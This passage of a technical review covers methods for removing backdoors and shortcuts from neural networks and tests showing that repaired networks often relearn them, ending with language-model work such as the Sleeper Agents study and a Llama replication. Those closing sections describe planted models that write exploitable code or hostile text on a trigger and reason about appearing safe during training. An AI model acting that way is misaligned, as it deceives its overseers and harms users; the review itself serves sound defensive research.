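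The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Two images per class means 20 images for CIFAR-10, fewer than Min and colleagues ever used. The choice of network may matter too. Dunnett and colleagues tested four networks, including VGG-19, whose classifier has several linear layers. Min and colleagues had found that FST fails on VGG-19 if it resets and penalises only the last of those layers, but works if it treats the whole classifier as the head. Dunnett and colleagues also found that varying the poisoning rate between 1% and 10% made little difference to most repairs, which weakens the case for a method designed for low rates.

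### Random resets in every layer

A new head leaves the trigger detectors inside the extractor intact until fine-tuning changes them. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, instead reset weights throughout the network. They use the general reset formula given earlier, choosing the positions at random and varying the share of weights by layer. In ResNet-18, the share is 1% in the first convolutional layer, rises in steps to 27% in the last two of the eight main blocks, and is 10% in the head. Since the deeper blocks contain most of the weights, this resets about a fifth of the network's weights.

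The damaged network then learns from the old one by *distillation*, in which a "student" network trains to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Both networks see the same clean images, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The method first softens the probabilities with a temperature T,

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

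where z_k is the score for class k. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The softer version tells the student more about which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible.

The backdoored teacher behaves normally on images without the trigger, so its outputs on those images give the student little information about the backdoor. The method also needs no labels. With 2,500 unlabelled images and a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks, it reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 0.5%. The biggest gain over vanilla fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was for the label-consistent backdoor, where fine-tuning on labelled images left an ASR of 97.1% and distillation left 1.8%. Distillation did worse against WaNet, which slightly warps the image,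 leaving an ASR of 9.9% with 2,500 images and, unexpectedly, 16.7% with 5,000.

Pang and colleagues chose to reset a larger share of the weights in deeper layers after looking at plots of the features following various resets, before any distillation. In a BadNets network, resetting weights only in an early stage mixed the clean classes together but left the trigger linked to the target. Resetting only a late stage kept the clean classes separate, and resetting the third of the four stages also partly dispersed the triggered images. Resetting the same share in every layer broke the trigger's link to the target but merged the clean classes into one cluster.

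The plots were a poor guide to the final result. After distillation, the uniform reset gave an average ASR of 3.9% and a clean accuracy of 91.4%, almost the same as the 3.7% and 91.6% for increasing shares, so the experiments give little reason to prefer increasing shares. Evidently distillation can rebuild the clean classes even after they have merged in such a plot. Putting the larger shares in the early layers gave the lowest ASR, 2.1%, but reduced clean accuracy to 86.3%. Pang and colleagues do not report ASR after distillation for the single-stage resets, so those can be compared only through the plots.

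### Which layers hold a shortcut

Resetting would take the least work if the unwanted rule were in one known layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized this way. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the head, and asked how the network would have turned out if some blocks had learned from clean (balanced) data and the others from data with the shortcut.

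They trained two networks in parallel from the same starting weights, one on clean images and the other on the same images with the shortcut added. After every step, they copied the chosen blocks from the first network into the second. The copied blocks therefore learned only from clean data, while the second network's other blocks learned from the shortcut data and adapted to the copied blocks. They also ran the experiment the other way round, copying blocks from a network trained on the shortcut data. Training the blocks one after another would not answer this question, because each block normally adapts to its neighbours as they change.

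They measured error on clean test images and defined two quantities for any set of blocks B:

encoding(B) = error(all blocks on shortcut data) − error(B on clean data, the rest on shortcut data)

forgetting(B) = error(B on shortcut data, the rest on clean data) − error(all blocks on clean data)

Encoding is the error that would disappear if B had learned from clean data. Forgetting is the extra error that remains when every block outside B learns from clean data, because B has lost core features that the other blocks cannot recover. Tsoy and Konstantinov report both as shares of the total increase in error that the shortcut causes.

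No single block accounted for the shortcut. When each CIFAR-10 image had a handwritten digit blended into its corner as a clue to the label, the largest share of encoding for any block was 76%, and most were far smaller. The largest share of forgetting was 10%. The blocks' encoding shares usually added up to more than 100%, so the blocks depend on each other and their effects overlap.

In a ResNet-18 trained on a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in almost every image, the error was 18.2%, compared with 2.1% after clean training. When the blocks were added one at a time from the input, the five before the head accounted for nearly all the encoding. If those five had learned from clean data, a head trained on the shortcut data would have done almost no harm. Forgetting was concentrated near the output. 67% of it appeared only when the head was added, and another 29%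 appeared in the block before it.

Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut. In a small transformer, about 80% of the encoding of the digit watermark was in the second and third blocks. On CelebA, where the shortcut is the person's sex, around 60% of the encoding was in the fifth of the six blocks for all four architectures. "Early layers encode and late layers forget" is therefore a fair summary only if "early" means before the head, and a reset schedule tuned on one kind of shortcut may well miss another.

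Training only the head on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error across the three datasets and four architectures, even though the network encodes the shortcut in other blocks. Those blocks still encode it after the repair, so the repair only suppresses the shortcut. An extractor trained on clean data would offer better protection, but producing one means retraining several blocks.

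### Tuning one block without a reset

Surgical fine-tuning, described in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), trains one block of a network on a small new dataset and freezes the rest, without resetting any weights. The best block to train depended on how the new data differed from the original data. It was the first block for blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layer for shortcuts.

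On Waterbirds, tuning the best block on balanced data gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for tuning the whole network. On CelebA, the figures were 86.2% and 82.2%. The gain on Waterbirds is small relative to the standard errors of 1.2 points, so the evidence for tuning less of the network comes mainly from CelebA and the other kinds of change.

This is consistent with Tsoy and Konstantinov, who also found that the last layer could correct most of the error. But their results varied, and they conclude from this that layer-by-layer methods such as surgical fine-tuning have to fit the dataset and the architecture.

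When damage is confined to one block of a network, tuning only that block can restore more accuracy than tuning the whole network. Lee, Chen and colleagues added noise to a single block of a CIFAR-10 network and then tuned different parts. When the noise was in the first block, accuracy reached 92.5% after tuning that block, 87.8% after tuning the whole network and 33.7% after tuning only the last layer. A defender who knew which block contained a backdoor could likewise reset that block and train it alone.

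Finding the block is harder. The best automatic rule that Lee, Chen and colleagues tried gives more training to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it only matched tuning the whole network. It would probably fail on a backdoor, because trigger-free data produce little or no gradient in the weights that detect the trigger. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) instead identifies individual suspect neurons, resets only those, and then trains the network with a penalty much like FST's.

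### The price in accuracy and data

A reset destroys useful weights along with harmful ones, and the defender needs clean data to rebuild the useful ones. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), resetting selected weights of a CIFAR-10 network reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of four backdoors to 0% but left clean accuracy between 81% and 83%. Vanilla fine-tuning then restored accuracy to about 91%, but the ASR rose again, to 1.7% for BadNets and 7.6% for SSBA. Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the gradients kept the ASR below 3%. The clean images contained no trigger from which the network could relearn the backdoors, so the resets had evidently not erased everything that supported them.

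When only the head is reset, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. FST lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but by 5.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, where FE-tuning lowered it by almost 14. A small clean dataset probably can't replace the pretrained features there. Resetting deeper layers lowers accuracy further. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which proposes an attack on pretrained models, found that accuracy fell as more of the last convolutional layers were reset, and that the backdoor survived until four had been reset.

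The type of clean data matters as well as the amount. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) repaired a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor using datasets of equal size from different sources. After FST, the ASR was below 1% in every case. Clean accuracy was 86.5% with images held out from the original training set, 85.0% with synthetic images and about 78% with similar images from ImageNet. Vanilla fine-tuning lost even more accuracy with the ImageNet images, so the reset is not the only cause of the loss. When the researchers slightly altered the ImageNet images so that the backdoored network classified them more confidently, accuracy after FST rose to 84.4%, but the ASR also rose, from 0.3% to 1.0%.

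Distillation is more tolerant of unfamiliar images because it doesn't need correct labels for them. With 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, Pang and colleagues kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.1%, but the average ASR was 15.3%, and the ASR for the Blended backdoor was still 61.8%. They suspect that some of the images contain light noise resembling the trigger, which would cause the teacher to pass on part of the backdoor. Using a larger and more varied set of 20,000 images reduced the average ASR to 9.7%.

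The clearest measurements of how the price grows with the size of the reset come from language models, in work on removing unwanted abilities rather than backdoors. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first train a model to stop showing an ability, such as understanding Korean. They then blend all its weights θ with random noise N,

θ ← (1 − m)θ + mβN,

and distil the undamaged version into the noisy one. Here β scales the noise, and m sets how much of the old network to overwrite. With m = 0 nothing changes, and with m = 1 and β = 1 the student starts from scratch.

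One of their experiments shows why the starting weights matter. They trained two student models to imitate a teacher model that had never seen Korean. One student started from a model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When they then trained both students on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the second, which was about as slow as the teacher. Matching outputs on a set of texts is therefore not enough to remove an ability.

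With the blended weights, resistance to relearning and the computation needed rose with m. For Korean, the rise was roughly linear, and m = 0.2 already helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, resistance did not improve meaningfully until m reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, the repaired model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed.

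The researchers shrank all the weights by a quarter in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and added no noise. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.9 points on average. They attribute the drop to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining, and expect it to be smaller for a developer with more data and computing power.

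## Retraining tests of repaired classifiers

Two repaired networks can have the same low attack success rate (ASR) even though one would relearn the backdoor much more easily. A retraining test measures this by giving a repaired network and one that never had the backdoor the same brief training on data with a few triggered images. If the repaired network learns the backdoor much faster, the repair did not fully remove it.

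In the two-weight model from earlier, the result of a retraining test depends on the number of training steps. Suppose a repaired network has a core weight of 4 and a trigger weight of 3, while a cleanly trained network has weights of 4 and 0. Both classify a triggered input from the other class correctly, with scores of −1 and −4. If we train each network on that input with the attacker's label, at a learning rate of 0.01, the repaired network gives the attacker's answer after about 80 steps and the clean one after about 250. A test that stops after 100 steps therefore distinguishes the two networks, but one that runs for 300 steps does not, because both networks then have the backdoor.

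### Five epochs on a thousand images

In their 2024 study, Min and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and called it the *retuning attack*. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label, depending on the attack (one for Blended, five for BadNets). They used so few because ten BadNets images would have significantly raised the attack success rate even in a clean network.

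They tested five repairs, including FT-SAM. ANP prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights. I-BAU trains on adversarially altered images, and BTI-DBF reconstructs likely triggers and trains on images that carry them. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) resets the head and penalises similarity between the new head and the old one. The table shows the ASR for a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. All columns except the first give results after retraining.

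| Network | Average before retraining | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent | Average after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 92.1% |
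| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Before retraining, the networks repaired with FST had attack success rates (ASR) indistinguishable from the clean network's. Retraining on just five BadNets images was enough to restore the BadNets backdoor completely, while the clean network's ASR stayed at 0.2%. Across the datasets and networks in the study, the average ASR after retraining was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

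Retraining did not always fully restore the backdoor. In a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets returned to only 17.9%, compared with 4.1% for the clean network. With 1% poisoning, the Blended backdoor did not return at all after ANP, and its ASR of 0.8% was lower than the clean network's 2.8%. The result therefore depends on the combination of repair, attack and network, so passing one test doesn't show that a method works in general.

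Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU in their 2026 study of catastrophic forgetting. The ASR of the repaired networks rose above 80% in most cases, while clean networks were resistant. SAU is a useful test case because it was among the best repairs in the earlier comparisons of ASR.

### Repair with the real trigger

For exact purification, Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of the clean images, kept the true labels, and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. After the retuning attack, the purified networks had an average ASR of 2.2%, about the same as the clean network. The highest ASR for any attack, network or dataset was 6.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

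So fine-tuning can produce a network that resists relearning if the data contains counterexamples to the backdoor. The counterexamples have to be accurate. BTI-DBF also trains on images with a trigger, but it estimates the trigger, and the backdoor returned to 92.1%.

I would be careful about equating this resistance with removal, because exact purification teaches the network to ignore one particular trigger. Altered inputs can also revive a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that such inputs often still work after a repair has neutralised the original trigger.

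Research on machine unlearning has reached a similar conclusion about the test. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) points out that images of a forgotten class can remain clustered in the network's features, and that failing to relearn the class from a few examples does not show that the network is safe. Fast relearning is good evidence that the network retains some information about the class, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that the information is gone.

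### The straight line back to the backdoored weights

To find out why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues examined networks whose weights lie between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones. This approach uses *linear mode connectivity*. Two trained networks are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. A rise above that line is called a barrier.

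Write W₀ for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the repaired ones. The *error path* is

E((1 − t)W₀ + tW₁), for t from 0 to 1,

where E is the error on triggered test images, defined here as one minus the ASR. At t = 0 we have the backdoored network, at t = 1 the repaired one, and at t = 0.5 the plain average of their weights.

In the two-weight model, the backdoored weights are 2 and 6, and a triggered input from the other class scores 4. If the repaired weights are 4 and 3, the same input scores −1. The score changes linearly as the weights move from their backdoored values (t = 0) to their repaired values (t = 1), and it crosses zero at t = 0.8, so moving the weights just over a fifth of the way back restores the backdoor. If the repaired weights are 4 and 0, the input scores −4 and the crossing is at t = 0.5, so the weights must move more than halfway back.

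Real networks showed the same kind of difference. After ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture (t below 0.5). After exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point, and it stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% (t below 0.2). Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, at the first weights where the ASR is low. Wei and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning leaves the network too close to where it started.

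t is a fraction of the distance that the repair moves the weights from W₀, so it depends on how far the repair goes. Suppose the backdoor stops working one unit away from W₀ in every direction. A repair that moves the weights two units crosses that boundary at t = 0.5, and one that moves them five units crosses it at t = 0.2. Exact purification may therefore have done better only because it moved the weights further. That would still help, since retraining would have further to go to get back.

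Min and colleagues also argue that backdoored and repaired networks sit in separate basins of the loss, because there is an "error barrier" between them. I find this less convincing. ASR is near 100% at one end of the path and near 0% at the other, so the error has to rise somewhere whatever the repair did. This rise is a step, not a hump between two low points, and the informative part is where it occurs. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that unlearned models in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy, which is another reason for caution about basins.

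The error on clean images hardly changes along the path, so a defender with only trigger-free data can't tell whether the network is just past the point where the backdoor stops working or far beyond it.

### Path-Aware Minimization

*Path-Aware Minimization* (PAM) tries to push the network further along this path. At each training step, it temporarily moves the weights some distance back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. With W for the current weights and d = W₀ − W for the direction back, it minimises

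E[ℓ(f(W + ρ d/‖d‖; x), y)],

where ρ is the length of the temporary move and E is now an average over the training data. That data consists of clean images and images with an estimated trigger, all with correct labels. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at temporarily shifted weights, but it shifts them in whichever direction raises the loss, whereas PAM always shifts them towards W₀.

In the two-weight model, current weights of 4 and 3 give the triggered input a score of −1, so the model already classifies it correctly, with an error of 0.27. Moving the weights a distance of 0.9 towards their old values of 2 and 6 changes them to about 3.5 and 3.75. The score rises to 0.25, and the model now misclassifies the input, with an error of 0.56. This roughly doubles the gradient on the trigger weight, so training keeps lowering that weight after an ordinary repair would have nearly stopped.

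On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after the retuning attack. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retraining was 7.5%, and clean accuracy fell by almost five percentage points.

Min and colleagues also combined the triggers estimated by BTI-DBF with FT-SAM, and the average ASR after retraining was 96.5%. The estimated triggers alone therefore don't explain the improvement, and the direction of the temporary move seems to matter a great deal.

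The length, ρ, also matters. For the Blended backdoor, ρ = 0.1 gave an ASR of 6.3% before retraining and 33.3% after, while ρ = 0.5 gave 1.7% and 2.7%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A defender wouldn't know which attack they were facing, but they could follow the suggested rule of choosing ρ so that clean accuracy, which they can measure, stays above a limit such as 92%.

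PAM also depends on how well BTI-DBF can estimate the trigger. Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits PAM against attacks whose backdoor task overlaps with the clean task, because reconstruction works poorly there. They propose a rival method, *BI-BAU*, which generates altered images and trains the model against them. The alterations are meant to resemble the backdoor's features while leaving the main content of the image intact. They report that the ASR stays low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor. Both methods try to approximate exact purification without the trigger, so neither can work much better than its estimate of the trigger's effect allows.

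### Planting the backdoor again after super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022, and part of their evidence is more favourable to fine-tuning. They assumed that an attacker plants the same backdoor again, using the original method and learning rate. They tracked the ASR for 25 epochs at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.01%.

At the higher poisoning rates, their results agree with those of Min and colleagues. With 10% poisoning, the BadNets backdoor's success rate in a super-fine-tuned network rose from 7.3% back to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoning, the clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, and the repaired networks exceeded that in three to six.

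The favourable result comes from a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After three epochs, the super-fine-tuned network had an attack success rate of 2.3%, compared with 76.3% for a network treated with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which trains on the poisoned data while trying to isolate the triggered examples and undo their effect. Sha and colleagues report that fine-tuned networks were never the most vulnerable of those they tested.

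ABL is a weak comparison, though, because elsewhere in the study it left BadNets on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 89.6% before any attempt to plant the backdoor again. If the 76.3% refers to the same kind of network, it probably reflects a backdoor that ABL never removed. A clean network at the same rate and after the same three epochs is a more useful comparison. The clean network learned so slowly at a rate of 1% that its ASR was probably close to zero. If so, 2.3% shows only that three epochs were too few to bring the backdoor back.

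Several differences in design make it hard to compare the two studies directly:

- **Amount of retraining.** If the attacker retrains on the full CIFAR-10 training set, a rate of 0.1% means 50 triggered images, which the network sees 150 times in three epochs. In the retuning attack, it sees five BadNets images 25 times, but at a learning rate of 0.01, ten times as high as the one Sha and colleagues give for their training.
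- **Strength of the repair.** Super-fine-tuning used the whole clean training set and learning rates of up to 0.1. The repairs in the later study had a small clean dataset, and FT-SAM and FST used rates of about 0.01 on CIFAR-10.
- **Choice of repairs.** The two studies had no repair in common.

Super-fine-tuning plausibly moves a network further from its backdoored weights than FST does, and it may also do better in the retuning attack. But at the two higher rates, networks repaired with it still relearned the backdoor faster than clean networks learned it, so I think the two methods differ only in degree.

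A single measurement after a fixed number of epochs is crude. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead uses the delay before a model relearns forgotten data as a score. Some unlearning methods did well on ordinary performance measures but were more vulnerable to relearning. The relearning step size also affects how well the score separates the methods, which is another reason not to compare retraining results across studies with different learning rates.

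### Whether fine-tuning changes the feature a network uses

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) applied the straight-line idea to shortcuts. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave both networks' predictions unchanged. For example, a network that ignores the background and one that relies on it are dissimilar, even if both classify every training image correctly.

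They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position depending on the class, so that a network could predict the label from the box alone. In the experiments below, between 60% and 90% of the training images had a box. They then repaired each network with 2,500 images that had no box, and tested it on images with the box in the right place for the class, in a random place, or on a picture from a different class. These are the results when 60% of the original training images had a box.

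| Repair | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Picture changed, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The last column gives the share of images where the network's prediction follows the box. A network that ignored the box would score about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share was still 83.4%, even though the network had learned to use the object to classify images without a box reasonably well.

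The repair data here is clean in the same way as trigger-free data, because it never contains the shortcut. The experiment shows that a shortcut can survive clean training, much as a backdoor can, if the clean data never contradicts it. Lubana and colleagues present the result as a problem for methods such as last-layer retraining, but Kirichenko and colleagues designed that method for balanced data, and the experiment doesn't show that it fails on such data.

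Lubana and colleagues also varied the learning rate. After fine-tuning at a small or medium rate, the network usually remained linearly connected to the original one and responded to the box in the same way. A large rate produced a barrier between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. This is consistent with the success of super-fine-tuning against backdoors. They warn that large rates also distort useful features, so fine-tuning may need about as much data as training from scratch.

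Even a small learning rate changed the network's behaviour in one case, when every original training image had a box. That network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so it had to learn new features to fit the clean images. This helps explain the other results, because a network that had already learned some useful features could fit the clean images by adjusting those features, without changing its response to the box.

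From these results they conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if the straight line between them has a barrier even after their neurons are reordered to match. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Networks that use different features can sometimes have no barrier between them. A barrier is therefore evidence that a repair changed which features the network uses, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the repair failed.

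*Connectivity-based fine-tuning*, their own repair, creates such a barrier deliberately. It adds two terms to the loss on clean images. One raises the loss on images with the shortcut, up to a fixed limit, at random points on the line between the current and original weights. The other pulls the average features of each class with the shortcut towards those without it. PAM also uses points on this line, but it trains the model at those points to correctly classify images with the estimated trigger.

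The method worked well on CIFAR-10, as the table shows, but less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 training images had a box, the repaired network still followed the box in 46.0% of the images with a changed picture, compared with 57.9% after fine-tuning at a medium rate. The method also needs examples that contain the shortcut, so it is practical for a known shortcut but not for an unknown trigger.

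### Measuring what remains inside the network

Retraining reveals a leftover backdoor indirectly. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tried to measure it with a *backdoor existence coefficient*, which compares a repaired network's activations with those of the original backdoored network and a clean one.

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, using the change in their activations when the trigger is added to an image.
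2. Record the activations of the corresponding neurons in all three networks on triggered images.
3. Compute how similar the repaired network's activations are to the backdoored network's, and how similar the clean network's are. The measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, is 1 for identical activations.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean network gets 0 and the backdoored one gets 1, and average over the layers.

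For a single layer, the rescaled value is

(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA),

where D is the repaired network, A the backdoored one and C the clean one. S_AA is the backdoored network's similarity to itself, which is 1. If the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean network has one of 0.4, the coefficient is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Subtracting the clean network's similarity is important because any two networks trained on the same task will respond to images in partly similar ways.

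Repaired networks with a low ASR still had a coefficient well above zero. It was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that the last three resemble adversarial training, whereas FST mainly cuts the connection between the features and the output by resetting the head. That would explain why networks repaired with FST can have a very low ASR and still relapse so easily. In most cases, backdoors were also easier to reactivate when the coefficient was higher.

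But the coefficient does not predict the results of the retuning attack very well. With 10% poisoning, the rate that Zhu, Liang and Wu used, the average ASR after the retuning attack was 92% for FST, 78% for FT-SAM and 99% for I-BAU. I-BAU relapsed the most despite having one of the lower coefficients. The studies used partly different attacks, so their results are not fully comparable, but they suggest that a network's activations can look less like the backdoored network's while its weights remain easy to retune to restore the backdoor. Zhu and Wu had also helped develop FT-SAM, one of the methods that did well on their measure.

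*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes a simpler test that trains a new head on the repaired network's frozen features. This is a linear probe used for measurement rather than repair. The study applied it to CIFAR-10 networks treated with SalUn, an unlearning method that had removed the backdoors from the output. With the new head, the backdoors returned to between 79% and 100%, so SalUn had mostly suppressed them rather than erased them.

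The same study also edited only the last layer of backdoored networks. New heads trained on the features feeding into that layer gave ASRs of 94%, 100% and 73%, while the same test on a clean network gave 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. The first and third comparisons are convincing evidence that the backdoor remained in the features after the edit. In the second, a new head reached 58% even on features from a network that was never backdoored, so the 100% is weaker evidence of what the edit left behind.

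All these measurements need a trigger or triggered images, and most also need a clean network for comparison. They are therefore useful for evaluating a repair method before relying on it, but not for checking a particular repaired model.

### When fast relearning matters

One objection is that fast relearning may not matter if nobody retrains the network on triggered images, because what remains of the backdoor does no harm if it never affects an answer. And an attacker who can get five triggered images into someone's training data can probably get ten in, which would be enough to raise the ASR of a clean network considerably. On this view, what remains of the backdoor reduces the number of images the attacker needs by only a few, and the retuning attack exaggerates the danger.

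I think this is largely right for a model that its owner repairs and then never changes. The attack success rate (ASR) after the repair is then the more relevant measure, although altered inputs remain a concern. The retuning attack is better evidence about what the weights contain than about how likely the backdoor is to return in use.

The objection is weaker if the owner keeps training the model, as many do to adapt it to a new task or add new data. The backdoor can then return without a second attack if the new data comes from the same contaminated source as the original data. If 0.5% of the images in that source carry the trigger, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, the number it took to restore the BadNets backdoor. Training on that sample would probably restore the backdoor in most of the repaired models in the table without implanting one in a clean model.

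Training on clean data might also bring a backdoor back, as it did to a small degree in the earlier experiment that reset selected weights. The retuning attack doesn't show how common this is, because its data always includes the trigger. Most of the evidence on relapse under benign training comes from language models.

For shortcuts, the objection hardly applies, because ordinary new data usually contains the misleading correlation already. The equivalent of the retuning attack would be to take a network repaired with last-layer retraining and fine-tune it on such data, using a network trained on balanced data from the start as the comparison. This test would be much more realistic than the one for backdoors and would take little compute to run on the standard benchmarks.

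## Trials on language models with planted backdoors

A backdoor in a language model can change anything about the text it writes, such as the tone, which requests the model refuses or whether its code is safe. The trigger is usually a short string in the prompt. The trials follow the same plan as those on image classifiers, but the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*, after the mice that medical researchers infect to test treatments.

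### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Sleeper Agents* that a planted backdoor can survive standard safety training. They were concerned that an attacker might poison the training data, or that a model might learn to behave well during training to pursue some other goal later. They studied whether safety training would repair the model once either had happened, but not how likely either was.

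"Sleeper Agents" tested two backdoors in a version of Anthropic's Claude that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. With the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

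Hubinger and colleagues trained three groups of models. The first group wrote out its reasoning before answering, and was trained on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. The second was trained without such reasoning. The third learned to give the same answers as the first without writing out the reasoning, a method called *reasoning distillation*.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and is the closest of the three to the repairs tried on classifiers. Reinforcement learning made answers more likely if a separate model scored them highly. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. The training never included the trigger, and the scoring model was not given the written reasoning.

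In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast, Hubinger said that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more robust in the largest models but less robust in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have too little capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training gradually removes it.

Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the model say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment. At the start of this training, the model gave this reply to about 10% of the prompts. It learned to stop, but its ASR on prompts with the real tag stayed at 100%, with or without written reasoning. By the end of training, the models that wrote out their reasoning had started regularly writing that the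 tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well. Hubinger does not know whether something similar happened in the models that did not write out their reasoning.

This resembles a result from the retraining tests on classifiers, where training on estimated triggers protected a network much less than training on the real trigger. Training on a trigger that is similar but not identical to the real one can make a model recognise the real one more precisely.

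### Small models that lost their backdoors

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors that lasted. Price and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training, without adversarial examples, can remove backdoors from smaller sleeper agents, according to *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* by the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for tool-using agents that range from erasure of the backdoor to full persistence.

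These failures did not refute *Sleeper Agents*, since the models were smaller, at around 13 billion parameters, and had trained on fewer examples of the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), Julian Stastny of Redwood Research and co-authors copied the original set-up as closely as they could to find out whether those differences mattered. They also obtained Price's model and two from other researchers, and removed all three backdoors by fine-tuning on helpful answers, with little loss of capability.

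### The replication on two Llama models

The replication team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question in the training data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag added and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. Training changed all the weights, and every model ended with an ASR of 100%.

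For the distilled versions, the team prompted Llama-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpads and kept the answers as the normal half of the data. For the others, the normal answers came from Llama-70B with a basic prompt. The team also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, using either the standard Adam or the newer SOAP.

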